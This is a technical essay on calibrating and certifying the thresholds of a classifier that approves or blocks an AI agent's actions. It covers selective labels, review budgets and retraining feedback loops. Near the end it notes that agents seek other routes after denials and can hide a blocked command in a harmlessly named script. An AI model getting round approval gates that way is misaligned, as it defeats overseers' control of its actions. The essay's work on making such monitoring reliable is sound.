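The original scores never fall below 0.05, so the rule blocks everything. Recalibration lowers the bottom band to 0.01, which is below the cutoff, so the rule allows the 800 actions in that band. Allowing them costs 400 for the eight harmful ones, while blocking them would cost 792. For this reason, *To do or not to do* (2021) requires that the probabilities used in the formula be calibrated.

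A team with labelled records can also skip the formula and search for the threshold with the lowest total cost. A threshold of 0.1 on the original scores also gives a total cost of 565, because it separates the same bands. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), thresholds found on validation data gave lower costs than the theoretical ones and were consistently higher. But the team must repeat the search whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated scores it only has to recompute a fraction.

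### When the costs are uncertain or vary

Choosing a threshold may not require a precise value for a deleted branch, which few organisations can give. In the example, any cost ratio between 9 and 99 puts the cutoff between 0.01 and 0.10, so the gate allows the bottom band and blocks the other two. The team only has to agree that one harmful action is worse than 9 needless blocks and less bad than 99.

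Suppose instead that the ratio could be 20 or 200. Allowing the bottom band would then cost 160 or 1,600, while blocking it costs 792 either way. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) handles such cases by minimising the worst cost across several possible sets of costs, which here means blocking. The weakness is that the choice depends on the most pessimistic estimate, however unlikely it is.

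The harm from a wrong approval also differs between actions. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each record can have its own threshold. If deleting a folder that the agent can rebuild is as bad as 5 needless blocks, the threshold is about 0.17. If wiping a production database is as bad as 1,000, the threshold is about 0.001. A single threshold for both would be too strict for the folder or too lax for the database. But a threshold of 0.001 works only if the classifier can reliably tell a risk of 0.0005 from one of 0.002. For the most damaging actions, a fixed rule that always requires human approval may be more dependable.

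### Setting a risk budget instead

A team that cannot quantify how bad a harmful action would be may still be able to set a risk budget, which is a limit on the false omission rate (the share of allowed actions that are harmful). It then allows as many actions as possible within that limit. In the example, allowing only the bottom band gives a rate of 1%, adding the middle band gives 2.4% (23 of 950), and allowing everything gives 4.3%. A 3% budget therefore allows the bottom and middle bands.

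If blocking a harmless action costs 1 and allowing a harmful one costs 50, allowing the middle band is a bad decision. Its 15 harmful actions would cost 750, while blocking all 150 actions in the band would cost 135. The budget permits the band because it limits only the average risk of the allowed actions, and the 800 safer actions lower that average. The cost rule avoids this problem because it applies to each group of actions separately.

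Because the budget applies to an average, irrelevant traffic also makes it easier to meet. If 10,000 harmless file reads passed through the same classifier, the gate could allow all 11,000 actions with a false omission rate of 0.4%, which meets a 1% budget despite a miss rate of 100%. A useful budget covers only the actions that need judgement, and the team should report the miss rate alongside it.

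If scores are perfectly calibrated, setting the threshold equal to the budget is safe, because every allowed action has a risk below the budget and so the average does too. Messoudi and Mansar show that when scores are miscalibrated, the false omission rate equals the average score of the allowed actions plus their average calibration error. Errors among blocked actions don't affect this rate. Overall ECE counts errors at every score and ignores their direction, so it is a poor guide to whether a threshold will stay within its budget.

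### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to choose a threshold without trusting the scores to be calibrated. It treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test on labelled records. For a limit on the false omission rate, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the budget α and the acceptable chance δ of certifying a threshold that breaks it, for example α = 3% and δ = 10%.
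2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to most permissive, before looking at the labelled sample.
3. For the first threshold, count the actions in the sample that it would allow, N, and the harmful ones among them, K.
4. Calculate how likely it would be to find K or fewer harmful actions among N if the true rate were exactly α. This is the p-value, and it comes from the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of K or fewer heads in N tosses of a biased coin.
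5. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
6. Use the most permissive certified threshold. If there is none, the gate has no certified way to allow actions and must fall back on blocking or asking.

Suppose the 1,000 actions in the three-band example are a fresh random sample, and the candidate thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.1, the gate would allow 800 actions, 8 of them harmful. If the true rate were 3%, only about 1 in 10,000 samples would have 8 or fewer harmful actions, so the threshold passes. At 0.5, the gate would allow 950 actions, 23 of them harmful. The observed rate of 2.4% is under the 3% budget, but a true rate of 3% would produce a result this low about 17% of the time. That is more than 10%, so the procedure stops and selects 0.1. If the sample had been twice as large with the same observed rate, 0.5 would have passed.

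With probability at least 1 − δ, no certified threshold has an actual false omission rate above α. Stopping at the first failure lets the team test every threshold at the full level δ, because the procedure can't certify any bad threshold without certifying the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ. Without a fixed order, the usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.1 and 100 candidates, each would need a p-value of at most 0.001 instead of 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that testing in a fixed order certified considerably more thresholds.

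The guarantee holds for any classifier, but it assumes that the labelled records are independent draws from the population in which the gate will operate. Agent logs can violate this assumption. Fifty near-identical commands from one session carry much less information than fifty commands from different sessions. A new version of the agent may propose different actions, and an attacker may look for harmful actions that score low. The certificate also has a 10% chance of error when δ is 10%, and drawing new samples until one passes increases that chance.

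### How many records rare harm requires

The binomial test gives the smallest sample that can support a claim about rare harm. If none of n allowed actions was harmful, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ gives

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α).

For a budget of 0.1% and 90% confidence, n is 2,302. Each harmful action found in the sample raises the requirement:

| Limit on the false omission rate | No harmful action found | One found | Two found |
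|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 | 531 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 3,900 | about 5,300 |

Only allowed actions count towards these numbers, and the sample must represent all allowed actions. Labelling 2,302 actions at five minutes each would take about 190 hours.

A good classifier may still fail, because even if the true rate is 0.05%, half of the budget, a sample of 2,302 contains at least one harmful action about 68% of the time. A team that expects to find one or two harmful actions should plan for a larger sample from the start, because adding records after a disappointing result invalidates the simple calculation.

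The labels must also be correct. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions, finding none in 2,302 supports a limit of 0.2%, twice the intended 0.1%. This is why 2,302 consecutive user approvals in a log do not establish any limit on the rate of harmful actions.

### A comparison of three threshold rules

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of setting a threshold when no person is available to ask. They focused on models that return a score for a fixed decision instead of writing text, which are marketed as "System One" models. They tested four commercial models, a small open model before and after additional training, and specialist baselines such as Qwen3Guard. Two of the six datasets covered harmful prompts, one covered prompt injection, one covered unsafe AI agent sessions, and two covered removing irrelevant documents from search results. In the document tasks, the worse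 mistake was discarding a relevant document.

The naive rule set the threshold equal to the budget. The empirical rule chose the most permissive threshold that stayed within the budget on labelled calibration data. Learn Then Test used the same data with δ = 10%. The researchers tried six budgets from 5% to 50% on 47 model-dataset pairs (282 settings) and measured the false omission rate on separate test data.

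| Rule | Settings with a measurable rate | Over budget | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

The empirical rule's result is close to expected, because the rule picks the threshold that only just meets the budget in the sample. The true rate is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it. The naive rule exceeded the limit less often but by much more, up to 73 points.

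The percentages make Learn Then Test look somewhat better than it is, because it certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, and these were presumably the harder ones. A fairer comparison uses only the settings where it returned a threshold. At a budget of 15% there were 24 such settings. Learn Then Test went over budget in one of them and the empirical rule in 16. The naive rule went over in 7 of the 23 where its rate was measurable. Learn Then Test still does better, though some of these breaches are small enough to be due to chance differences in the test data.

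Learn Then Test achieved this with lower utility, which Messoudi and Mansar measure as the share of harmless inputs allowed or irrelevant documents removed. In the same 24 settings, its utility averaged about 7 percentage points below the empirical rule's, with differences from 0 to 21 points. The loss was larger in settings without any certified threshold, where the system has to block everything. That happened in 23 of 47 cases at a budget of 15% and in 37 of 47 at 5%. The additionally trained model could allow 89% of the safe agent sessions at a budget of 15%, but only 13% at 10%.

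Calibration again varied widely between datasets. The ECE of one commercial model, Jev, ranged from 0.034 on a set of harmful prompts to 0.29 on scientific documents. With the threshold at 0.15, Jev's false omission rate was 3.3% on that set of harmful prompts but 20.8% on another.

A poorly calibrated model could still support a useful decision rule if it ranked inputs well. Qwen3Guard ranked prompt-injection attempts well despite its high ECE. A naive threshold of 0.15 let almost everything through, and 47.8% of the allowed inputs were attacks (the false omission rate). A threshold chosen with Learn Then Test lowered this rate to 13.5% while still allowing 93% of harmless inputs. On questions from Stack Overflow, the small open model's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.160 after additional training, but only the trained version ranked documents well enough to get a certificate at 15%.

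The results do not transfer directly to approval gates. Between 44% and 67% of the test cases were positive, meaning harmful or, in the document tasks, relevant. At a gate where 1% of actions are harmful, allowing everything would satisfy all six budgets. A threshold that gives a false omission rate of 10% when half the data is harmful would give about 0.1% at such a gate, if the miss rate and false alarm rate stayed the same. The certificate would still be valid, but the threshold would be stricter than necessary. During an attack, the base rate could rise and push the false omission rate over the budget even if the classifier did not change.

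The calibration sets held between 250 and 1,051 cases, too few to certify a limit of 0.1%. Only one dataset involved agents, and its task was to judge whether a recorded session had been unsafe, rather than whether to allow the next command.

### When the gate can ask a person

Asking a person is a third option, with its own cost, C_r, for the reviewer's time and the delay. If the reviewer always decides correctly, asking is worthwhile when C_r is lower than the expected cost of allowing and also lower than the expected cost of blocking. The gate therefore allows actions with a risk below C_r ÷ C_fn, blocks those above 1 − C_r ÷ C_fp, and asks about the rest. With C_fp = 1, C_fn = 50 and C_r = 0.2, the two thresholds are 0.004 and 0.8.

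That includes all 1,000 actions in the recalibrated example. Reviewing them would cost 200, far less than the 565 without review, but it would defeat the purpose of having a classifier. If the reviewer can handle only 150 actions, the best ones to review are those where a correct answer saves most:

| Risk | Best decision without asking | Expected cost of that decision | Saving from a correct review |
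|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Allow | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | Block | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | Block | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Reviewers take the middle band before the riskiest actions, because the gate would block the riskiest ones anyway, and that is usually less of a mistake. Reviewing the band's 150 actions lowers the total cost from 565 to 460. In effect, limited attention raises the cost of asking a question. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that the standard cost threshold is fixed and depends only on the costs of mistakes, and adjusts it for limited resources. The range of scores that lead a gate to ask a question should likewise narrow when reviewers are busy.

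All of this depends heavily on the reviewer being right. If the reviewer approves a share r of the harmful actions they see and never rejects a harmless one, asking about an action with a risk of 0.10 costs 0.2 + 5r, compared with 0.9 for blocking it. Asking is therefore worse than blocking once the reviewer approves more than 14% of the harmful actions. At a risk of 0.40, the limit is only 2%. At a risk of 0.01, where the alternative is to allow the action, asking is still better even if the reviewer approves half of the harmful actions. An inattentive reviewer is therefore more useful for checking actions the classifier would have allowed than for releasing actions it would have blocked.

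Learn Then Test can certify a gate that refers uncertain actions to a person. Angelopoulos and colleagues had an image classifier abstain whenever its highest score was too low, and they controlled the error rate among the images it did label. The method can also enforce several limits at once. A team could test pairs of thresholds against one limit on the share of allowed actions that are harmful and another on the share of blocked actions that are harmless, accepting only pairs that pass both tests.

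### Keeping the risk estimate separate from the policy

The cost rule assumes that changing the costs moves the threshold but not the estimated probability. That assumption may fail when one prompt gives a language model the costs and asks for both a probability and a decision. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as code reviewers on 720 proposed patches for 360 software issues. Each issue had one patch that had passed its automated tests and one that had failed. The models estimated each patch's probability of failure and accepted or rejected it under two prompts that differed only in the costs and threshold. One prompt used equal costs and a threshold of 0.5. The other made a bad acceptance ten times as costly as a wrong rejection and used a threshold of about 0.091.

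When the policy changed, the stated probabilities moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of that is ordinary variation, because the models also gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. In a smaller comparison with repeated prompts, the policy change added 2 to 7 points to that variation, though the addition for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not be distinguished from zero. In a controlled set of cases, three of the four models stated risks that were 7 to 10 points lower on average under the stricter policy, which penalized mistakes more heavily, while the fourth barely changed. Random variation does not explain this downward shift. In one condition, Mistral-medium-3.5 repeated the printed threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of the matched controls.

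The models' decisions also suffered under the 10:1 policy, costing between 1.37 and 3.74 per issue, while rejecting every patch would have cost 1. When Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 10:1 threshold in code, the cost fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, made the highest-cost decisions of the four models when the prompt mentioned a policy, although it gave the best risk estimates without one.

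Separation did not make the scores good enough to use at a cost ratio of 10:1. Kudum and colleagues also built a pipeline in which the reviewer saw no policy, a second model supplied an independent score, and code recalibrated and combined the two scores. With equal costs, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches and did better than the recalibrated reviewer alone, but at 10:1 it accepted none. The reviewers' Brier scores were between 0.22 and 0.25, and answering 50% for every patch would give 0.25, so hardly any patch could score as safe enough to accept.

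The experiment concerned code review on a balanced set of patches, and it changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so it cannot show which of them affected the models. Kudum and colleagues also accept that a single prompt might work if the model had to commit to a probability before seeing the costs. Still, separating the risk estimate from the costs and threshold is the better default for an approval gate, because it takes little extra work and lets a team change the threshold without wondering whether old scores still mean the same thing. Claude Code's fast filter mixes the two by including an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If Anthropic used the probability of "yes" as a risk score, changing that instruction could alter every action's score.

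Rules that define which actions are unauthorised, such as a rule against deleting other teams' branches, belong in the classifier's prompt because changing them should change the scores. Information about how common harm is belongs there for the same reason. When Kudum and colleagues lowered the stated failure rate from 50% to 10%, all four models lowered their estimates, as they should have. The costs of mistakes and the threshold belong in the code that turns a score into a verdict.

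## What a log of reviewed actions leaves out

A threshold can determine which actions get a harm label as well as which ones run. If people review only the actions that score 0.30 or more, the log holds judgements on those actions and none on the rest. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). When an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, the labelled cases are not a random sample, so a classifier's results on them can be misleading.

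In the three-band example, reviewers would see 200 of the 1,000 actions and find 35 harmful ones. All 35 scored at or above the threshold, so the log shows no misses. But the bottom band contains 8 more harmful actions, which ran without anyone looking at them. The classifier's true recall is therefore 35 out of 43, or 81%. Other measures calculated from the log are wrong too, counting a harmless action sent to review as a false alarm:

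| Measure | Reviewed actions only | All 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are harmful | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| Recall | 100% | 81% |
| False alarm rate | 100% | 17% |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The false alarm rate appears to be 100% because the classifier flagged every harmless action that has a label. The ranking looks mediocre because the log lacks labels for the 792 harmless actions that the classifier put at the bottom.

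The frequencies of harm in the two reviewed bands, 0.10 and 0.40, are still correct, because only the score determined which actions were reviewed. An analyst can recalibrate those two scores but has no data for scores below the threshold. Platt scaling still produces values there. Fitted to the two reviewed bands, it maps a score of 0.05 to about 0.020, twice the true frequency. That is just above the cutoff of 1 ÷ 51 (0.0196) from the earlier cost example, so a gate using the extrapolated score would block all 800 actions in the bottom band and raise the total cost from 565 to 957.

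### Denied actions have no consequences

A reviewer's judgement of an action doesn't show what the action would do. If the gate blocks the branch deletion, nobody learns whether a colleague would have lost work. The log therefore lacks consequences for flagged actions that were blocked, and careful reviews of actions that fell below the classifier's threshold.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that exist only if the decision-maker accepts the case. An approval gate produces both. After a blocked branch deletion, a reviewer can still establish whether the deletion would have broken company policy, and can check whether the branches held work that existed nowhere else, because they are still on the server. It is harder to establish whether a blocked change to a production database would have brought down the website,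 though an engineer may be able to run the change on a copy. Most of the fields that have studied selective labels have no equivalent test. A court that detains a defendant, for example, cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released.

When no such check is possible, researchers sometimes use expert opinion instead. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. It applies the usual measures to patients whose outcome is certain, and for the others it compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' agreement to fill in some of the missing labels. For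 instance, if every reviewer denies commands that wipe a production database, an analyst might label those commands harmful without waiting for one to cause damage. This assumes that experts who agree are right, so a mistake shared by all reviewers would end up in the labels.

### The same problem in medicine, credit and bail

Medical researchers described this problem decades before machine learning researchers did, and they call it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a limit such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy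 Studies in Radiology*, when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, researchers overestimate the test's sensitivity (recall) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The same two errors appear in the three-band log.

Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. For each test result, the analyst uses the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to calculate the expected number among the unverified. This is valid if, among patients with the same result, doctors did not choose whom to examine according to anything else that predicts the disease. It also requires some verified patients at every result, which a strict threshold does not provide. Even when this requirement is met, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic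 studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that the corrections fail when there are few false negatives, as with 8 harmful actions among 800.

Filling the gap with weaker evidence, such as treating an allowed action as harmless if nobody complained, can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. A study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries, had a similar problem. Of the 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, only 57 went on to have angiography, the reference examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of an embolism afterwards. Using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. A team that reviews flagged actions closely but waits for complaints about the rest should expect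 the same bias.

Lenders have the opposite problem. They learn whether an applicant defaults only if they grant the loan. Estimating the missing outcomes is called reject inference. The simplest method assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics, such as income and credit history. But a loan officer may have noticed something that is not in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces that assumption with an explicit limit on how much the two groups may differ. Rambachan and colleagues applied this method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences suggested that the credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large those differences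 would have to be for the true disparity to be zero, so that readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

Some lenders use a substitute outcome, such as whether the rejected applicant defaulted on another company's loan. Approval logs occasionally offer better evidence, because a user who denies a command may later type it by hand, which reveals its actual consequences. These cases are unlikely to be representative, though, since the user presumably ran the command after deciding it was safe.

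*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm with American judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether the defendants a judge released fled or committed a crime, so they show what happens when the algorithm is stricter than the judge. They can't show what happens when it is more lenient, because the defendants it would have released were in jail.

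*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a way around this called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. The analyst starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known. The algorithm then jails the riskiest of them until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the analyst compares the two crime rates. The approach of Kleinberg and colleagues requires that courts assign cases to judges at random, and that judges differ in leniency but are equally good at using information the algorithm lacks. If lenient judges were better at reading a defendant's manner in court, the people they released would be safer than their files suggest, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the judges' skill to the algorithm. In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without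 jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime.

An approval log is one-sided in the same way, because it records outcomes only for actions that ran. If a gate blocks at 0.50 and lets 950 actions run, a team that knows which of them did harm can work out what a threshold of 0.30 would have prevented. If the threshold had been 0.30 from the start, the outcomes alone could not show what harm a threshold of 0.50 would allow. Contraction, which estimates the effect of stricter decisions from the cases that the most lenient reviewer approved, could work for a company that randomly assigns requests to a shared pool of reviewers. It doesn't work when users approve their own agents' actions, because a database administrator and a student see very different commands.

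D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the general difficulty to evaluation data that come from the decision system a team wants to improve. He was commenting on new methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for estimating performance from such data and demonstrated in criminal justice. A team running an approval gate can usually have a random sample of allowed actions reviewed without changing what happens to anyone, an option that courts and hospitals often lack.

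### Weighting each reviewed action

If some kinds of action are more likely to get a review than others, the analyst can correct for it by giving each reviewed action a weight. Let e be the probability that someone reviews an action, and let Y again be its harm label (1 or 0). The analyst adds Y ÷ e to the total when the action gets a review and nothing when it doesn't. The expected contribution of one action is

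e × (Y ÷ e) + (1 − e) × 0 = Y.

Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each reviewed action by one over its chance of review. An action with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar ones that nobody reviewed. The expected weighted count of harmful actions is therefore the true number among all actions. The same weights work for any average over actions, including the Brier score and the frequency of harm in a bin.

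Suppose the team keeps reviewing everything that scores 0.30 or more, and adds a random audit, in which each of the 800 actions in the bottom band has a 10% chance of review. The 200 flagged actions have a weight of 1 and the audited ones a weight of 10. On average, the audit finds 0.8 of the 8 harmful actions, which adds 8 to the 35 from the upper bands and gives the correct total of 43. But no audit finds 0.8 of an action. The possible results are:

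| Harmful actions found in the audit | Chance | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 35 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 45 | 78% |
| 2 | 15% | 55 | 64% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 65 or more | 54% or less |

The estimated total is unbiased, but any single estimate can be far off, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The chance of finding none of the 8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the team would then see the same perfect recall as without an audit. A team in that position shouldn't report 100%. Even if the band contained 21 harmful actions, an audit of this size would miss all of them about 11% of the time, so a clean audit is still compatible with a recall of 62.5%. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 8, the team would have to audit about a quarter of the band. (Recall is also slightly biased, because it is a ratio. Its average over many audits would be 84%, compared with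 the true 81%.)

The weights must reflect how the actions were chosen for review. Suppose that, instead of an audit, users review 80 actions in the bottom band because they seem odd, and these include 6 of the band's 8 harmful actions. An analyst who sees that 10% of the band was reviewed and multiplies by ten will estimate 60 harmful actions instead of 8. If users mostly check commands they understand, and those are the safe ones, the estimate will be too low. In a random audit, a random number generator chooses the actions, so the probability of review is known and doesn't depend on whether an action is harmful.

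Small review probabilities make estimates unstable even when the probabilities are correct. If the audit covers only 1% of the band, a single harmful action counts as 100 and lowers the estimated recall from 100% to 26%. Analysts can reduce such swings with a doubly robust estimator, which predicts the harm label of every action with a model, then uses the weighted reviews to estimate and remove the model's average error. The estimate is approximately correct if either the predictions or the review probabilities are correct. If the predictions are good, little error remains for the weights to magnify.

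### Actions with no chance of review

Without the audit, an action that scores 0.05 has a review probability of zero, so its weight would be 1 ÷ 0. A more careful formula doesn't help, because the log would look the same whether the bottom band contained 8 harmful actions or 800. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing algorithms with human decisions. When the human may have had extra information, the data generally give only a range. A single figure requires that the recorded information account for which labels are missing and that every kind of case had some chance of being labeled.

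An analyst can still calculate the range. How narrow it is depends on what they are willing to assume:

| What the analyst assumes or does | Harmful actions in the bottom band | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0 to 800 | 4% to 100% |
| Risk changes by at most 0.6 points per point of score | 0 to 200 | 15% to 100% |
| The bottom band is no riskier than the middle band | 0 to 80 | 30% to 100% |
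| A 10% random audit that finds no harm | 0 to 21, with 90% confidence | 62.5% to 100% |

The limit of 0.6 in the second row is the slope between the two reviewed bands, where the frequency of harm rises from 0.10 to 0.40 as the score rises from 0.30 to 0.80. The risk could change faster below the threshold. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use this kind of limit in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* to bound the repayment chances of rejected loan applicants. They point out that a lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn the limit from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The assumption in the third row fails if an attacker has found harmful commands that score low, though it may seem safe for a classifier that usually ranks well.

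The bounds of Rambachan and colleagues apply when people review some actions in the bottom band but choose which ones. Suppose users looked at 80 of the 800 actions and found one harmful, a rate of 1.25%. If the analyst accepts that the rate among the other 720 is within one percentage point of that, they contain between about 2 and 16 harmful actions, and recall is between 67% and 93%. A team that needs a recall of at least 70% can tolerate 14 harmful actions among the 720, a rate of 1.9%. Recall therefore meets the target unless the harmful rate is more than about 0.7 percentage points higher among the unreviewed actions than among the reviewed ones. The team can discuss whether a gap that large is likely, which is easier than arguing about "bias" in general.

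### When reviews retrain the classifier

So far, the classifier has stayed the same while people collected labels. In practice a team may use the labels to improve it, which creates a loop:

1. The threshold determines which actions people review.
2. Their judgements become the labels for the next version of the classifier.
3. The new version gives different scores.
4. Different actions therefore land above the threshold, and the cycle repeats.

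Suppose the team labels every unreviewed action as harmless, perhaps because no one reported a problem. The 8 harmful actions in the bottom band are then mislabelled, and the new classifier learns to give similar actions even lower scores. Those actions stay below the threshold, so nobody reviews them, and the team labels them as harmless again in the next round of training data. The process appears to the team to have worked, because the classifier's scores match its labels and the classifier has stopped changing.

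Excluding unreviewed actions avoids those false labels, but underestimates of risk still accumulate. Say the 150 actions in the middle band consist of 15 kinds of command, each used ten times and each harmful one time in ten. The chance that ten uses include no harmful one is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so about five kinds will look harmless. If the retrained classifier scores those five near zero, they leave review for good, and no new reviews correct their scores. After another round with the same amount of data, about three or four of the remaining ten will follow. A kind that looks too dangerous by chance stays in review, where more data will correct the estimate.

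In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved how far such a loop can go, using a model in which one police officer chooses each day between two neighbourhoods. The choice works like drawing a ball from an urn, with one colour for each neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in, which makes a return visit more likely. When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate. When the rates are equal, the visits settle into a split that depends on the urn's starting balls and on early luck, and more data never corrects it.

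Much the same thing would happen in an approval system that divided limited reviewing time among tools according to how many harmful actions reviewers had found with each. If two tools had nearly equal risks, one could still end up getting all the reviewing time. The record of harmful actions would seem to justify this, since every recent one would involve that tool.

Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop, because the police receive them wherever the officer is. At a gate, the equivalent would be users' reports of damage from actions the classifier allowed. Ensign and colleagues used estimated drug crime rates for two Oakland districts, one of which should get 56.7% of visits. When the model learned only from crimes the officer discovered, it sent every visit to that district. Giving equal weight to residents' reports lowered the district's long-run share to about 60%. This result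 assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere. The same assumption may fail at a gate, because users may not notice a leaked password for months but will complain immediately about a deleted folder.

The remedy is a form of inverse-probability weighting. If the officer visits one neighbourhood 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. In the urn simulations, the shares then approached the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without altering the program. Its predictions had fluctuated wildly from run to run, and with the filter they stayed around the right ratio, though they were still noisy. Discarding data only works if both neighbourhoods keep getting some visits, so it can't fill the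 gap in a log when reviewers have stopped seeing a kind of action altogether.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining on selected labels can go badly wrong even if the population never changes. In one example, all of a lender's applicants would repay, and one in ten has a certain feature. The lender's model has a single parameter, the weight it gives that feature in an applicant's favour, which ranges from zero to some maximum. With complete data, the best weight is zero. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it accepts only applicants with the feature. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to the maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

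In a more realistic lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, Valdrighi and colleagues compared several remedies with a model that had every label. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator kept getting worse, which they attribute to the fixed threshold, because it gave rejected applicants no chance of acceptance. The method that came closest to the model with every label assumed nearly the worst about each rejected applicant, within bounds estimated from similar applicants whom the lender had accepted at some point. In the main comparison, however, the researchers gave this method the correct limit on how quickly repayment chances can change.

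### When the agent adapts to the gate

A gate can also change the actions themselves. After a denial, an agent may look for another way to continue, as it did after four of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot. The field that studies such effects is called performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) illustrates it with traffic forecasts. If enough drivers take the route that an app predicts will be fastest, that route becomes congested and the prediction is wrong.

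Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles down under these conditions. Each retrained model is the best one for the data that the previous model brought about. The result depends on three quantities:

- ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit.
- β is how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.
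- γ is how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum.

Retraining two versions of a model leaves them at most εβ ÷ γ times as far apart as they were. When this factor is below 1, the differences shrink with every round and the process converges to one stable model. Otherwise, it may not converge. In the simplest counterexample of Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is above one half and always 1 when it is below, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

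An approval gate could go through a similar cycle. Suppose the classifier gives high scores to commands that delete remote branches, and the agent responds by deleting only branches whose work has already been merged. Reviewers then see only harmless deletions. The retrained classifier lowers the scores, so the agent no longer has to be selective, and careless deletions return. The reviewers judged every deletion correctly, but their decisions reflected how the agent behaved under the stricter gate.

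If the loop does settle, the scores match what happens while the classifier is in use, but another model may still have a lower error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For one choice of numbers, retraining moves the predicted chance of heads from 0.70 to 0.74 and then towards 0.75, where the coin does land heads 75% of the time. Predicting 0.83 would give a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though heads would come up only 77% of the time, because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable. Neither calibration nor squared error measures how much harm occurs, so a team can't conclude from a stable, well-calibrated classifier that its gate prevents more damage than a different one would.

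The convergence result also assumes that every action gets a label. If unreviewed actions count as harmless, retraining can settle on a classifier calibrated only to its own labels.

The log also leaves out how the agent adapts to the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who alter details such as their number of credit lines to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little and diverged when they could change a lot. An agent can similarly put a blocked command into a script with a harmless-looking name. Because it can try again within seconds, the change may appear in the same session, long before anyone retrains the classifier.

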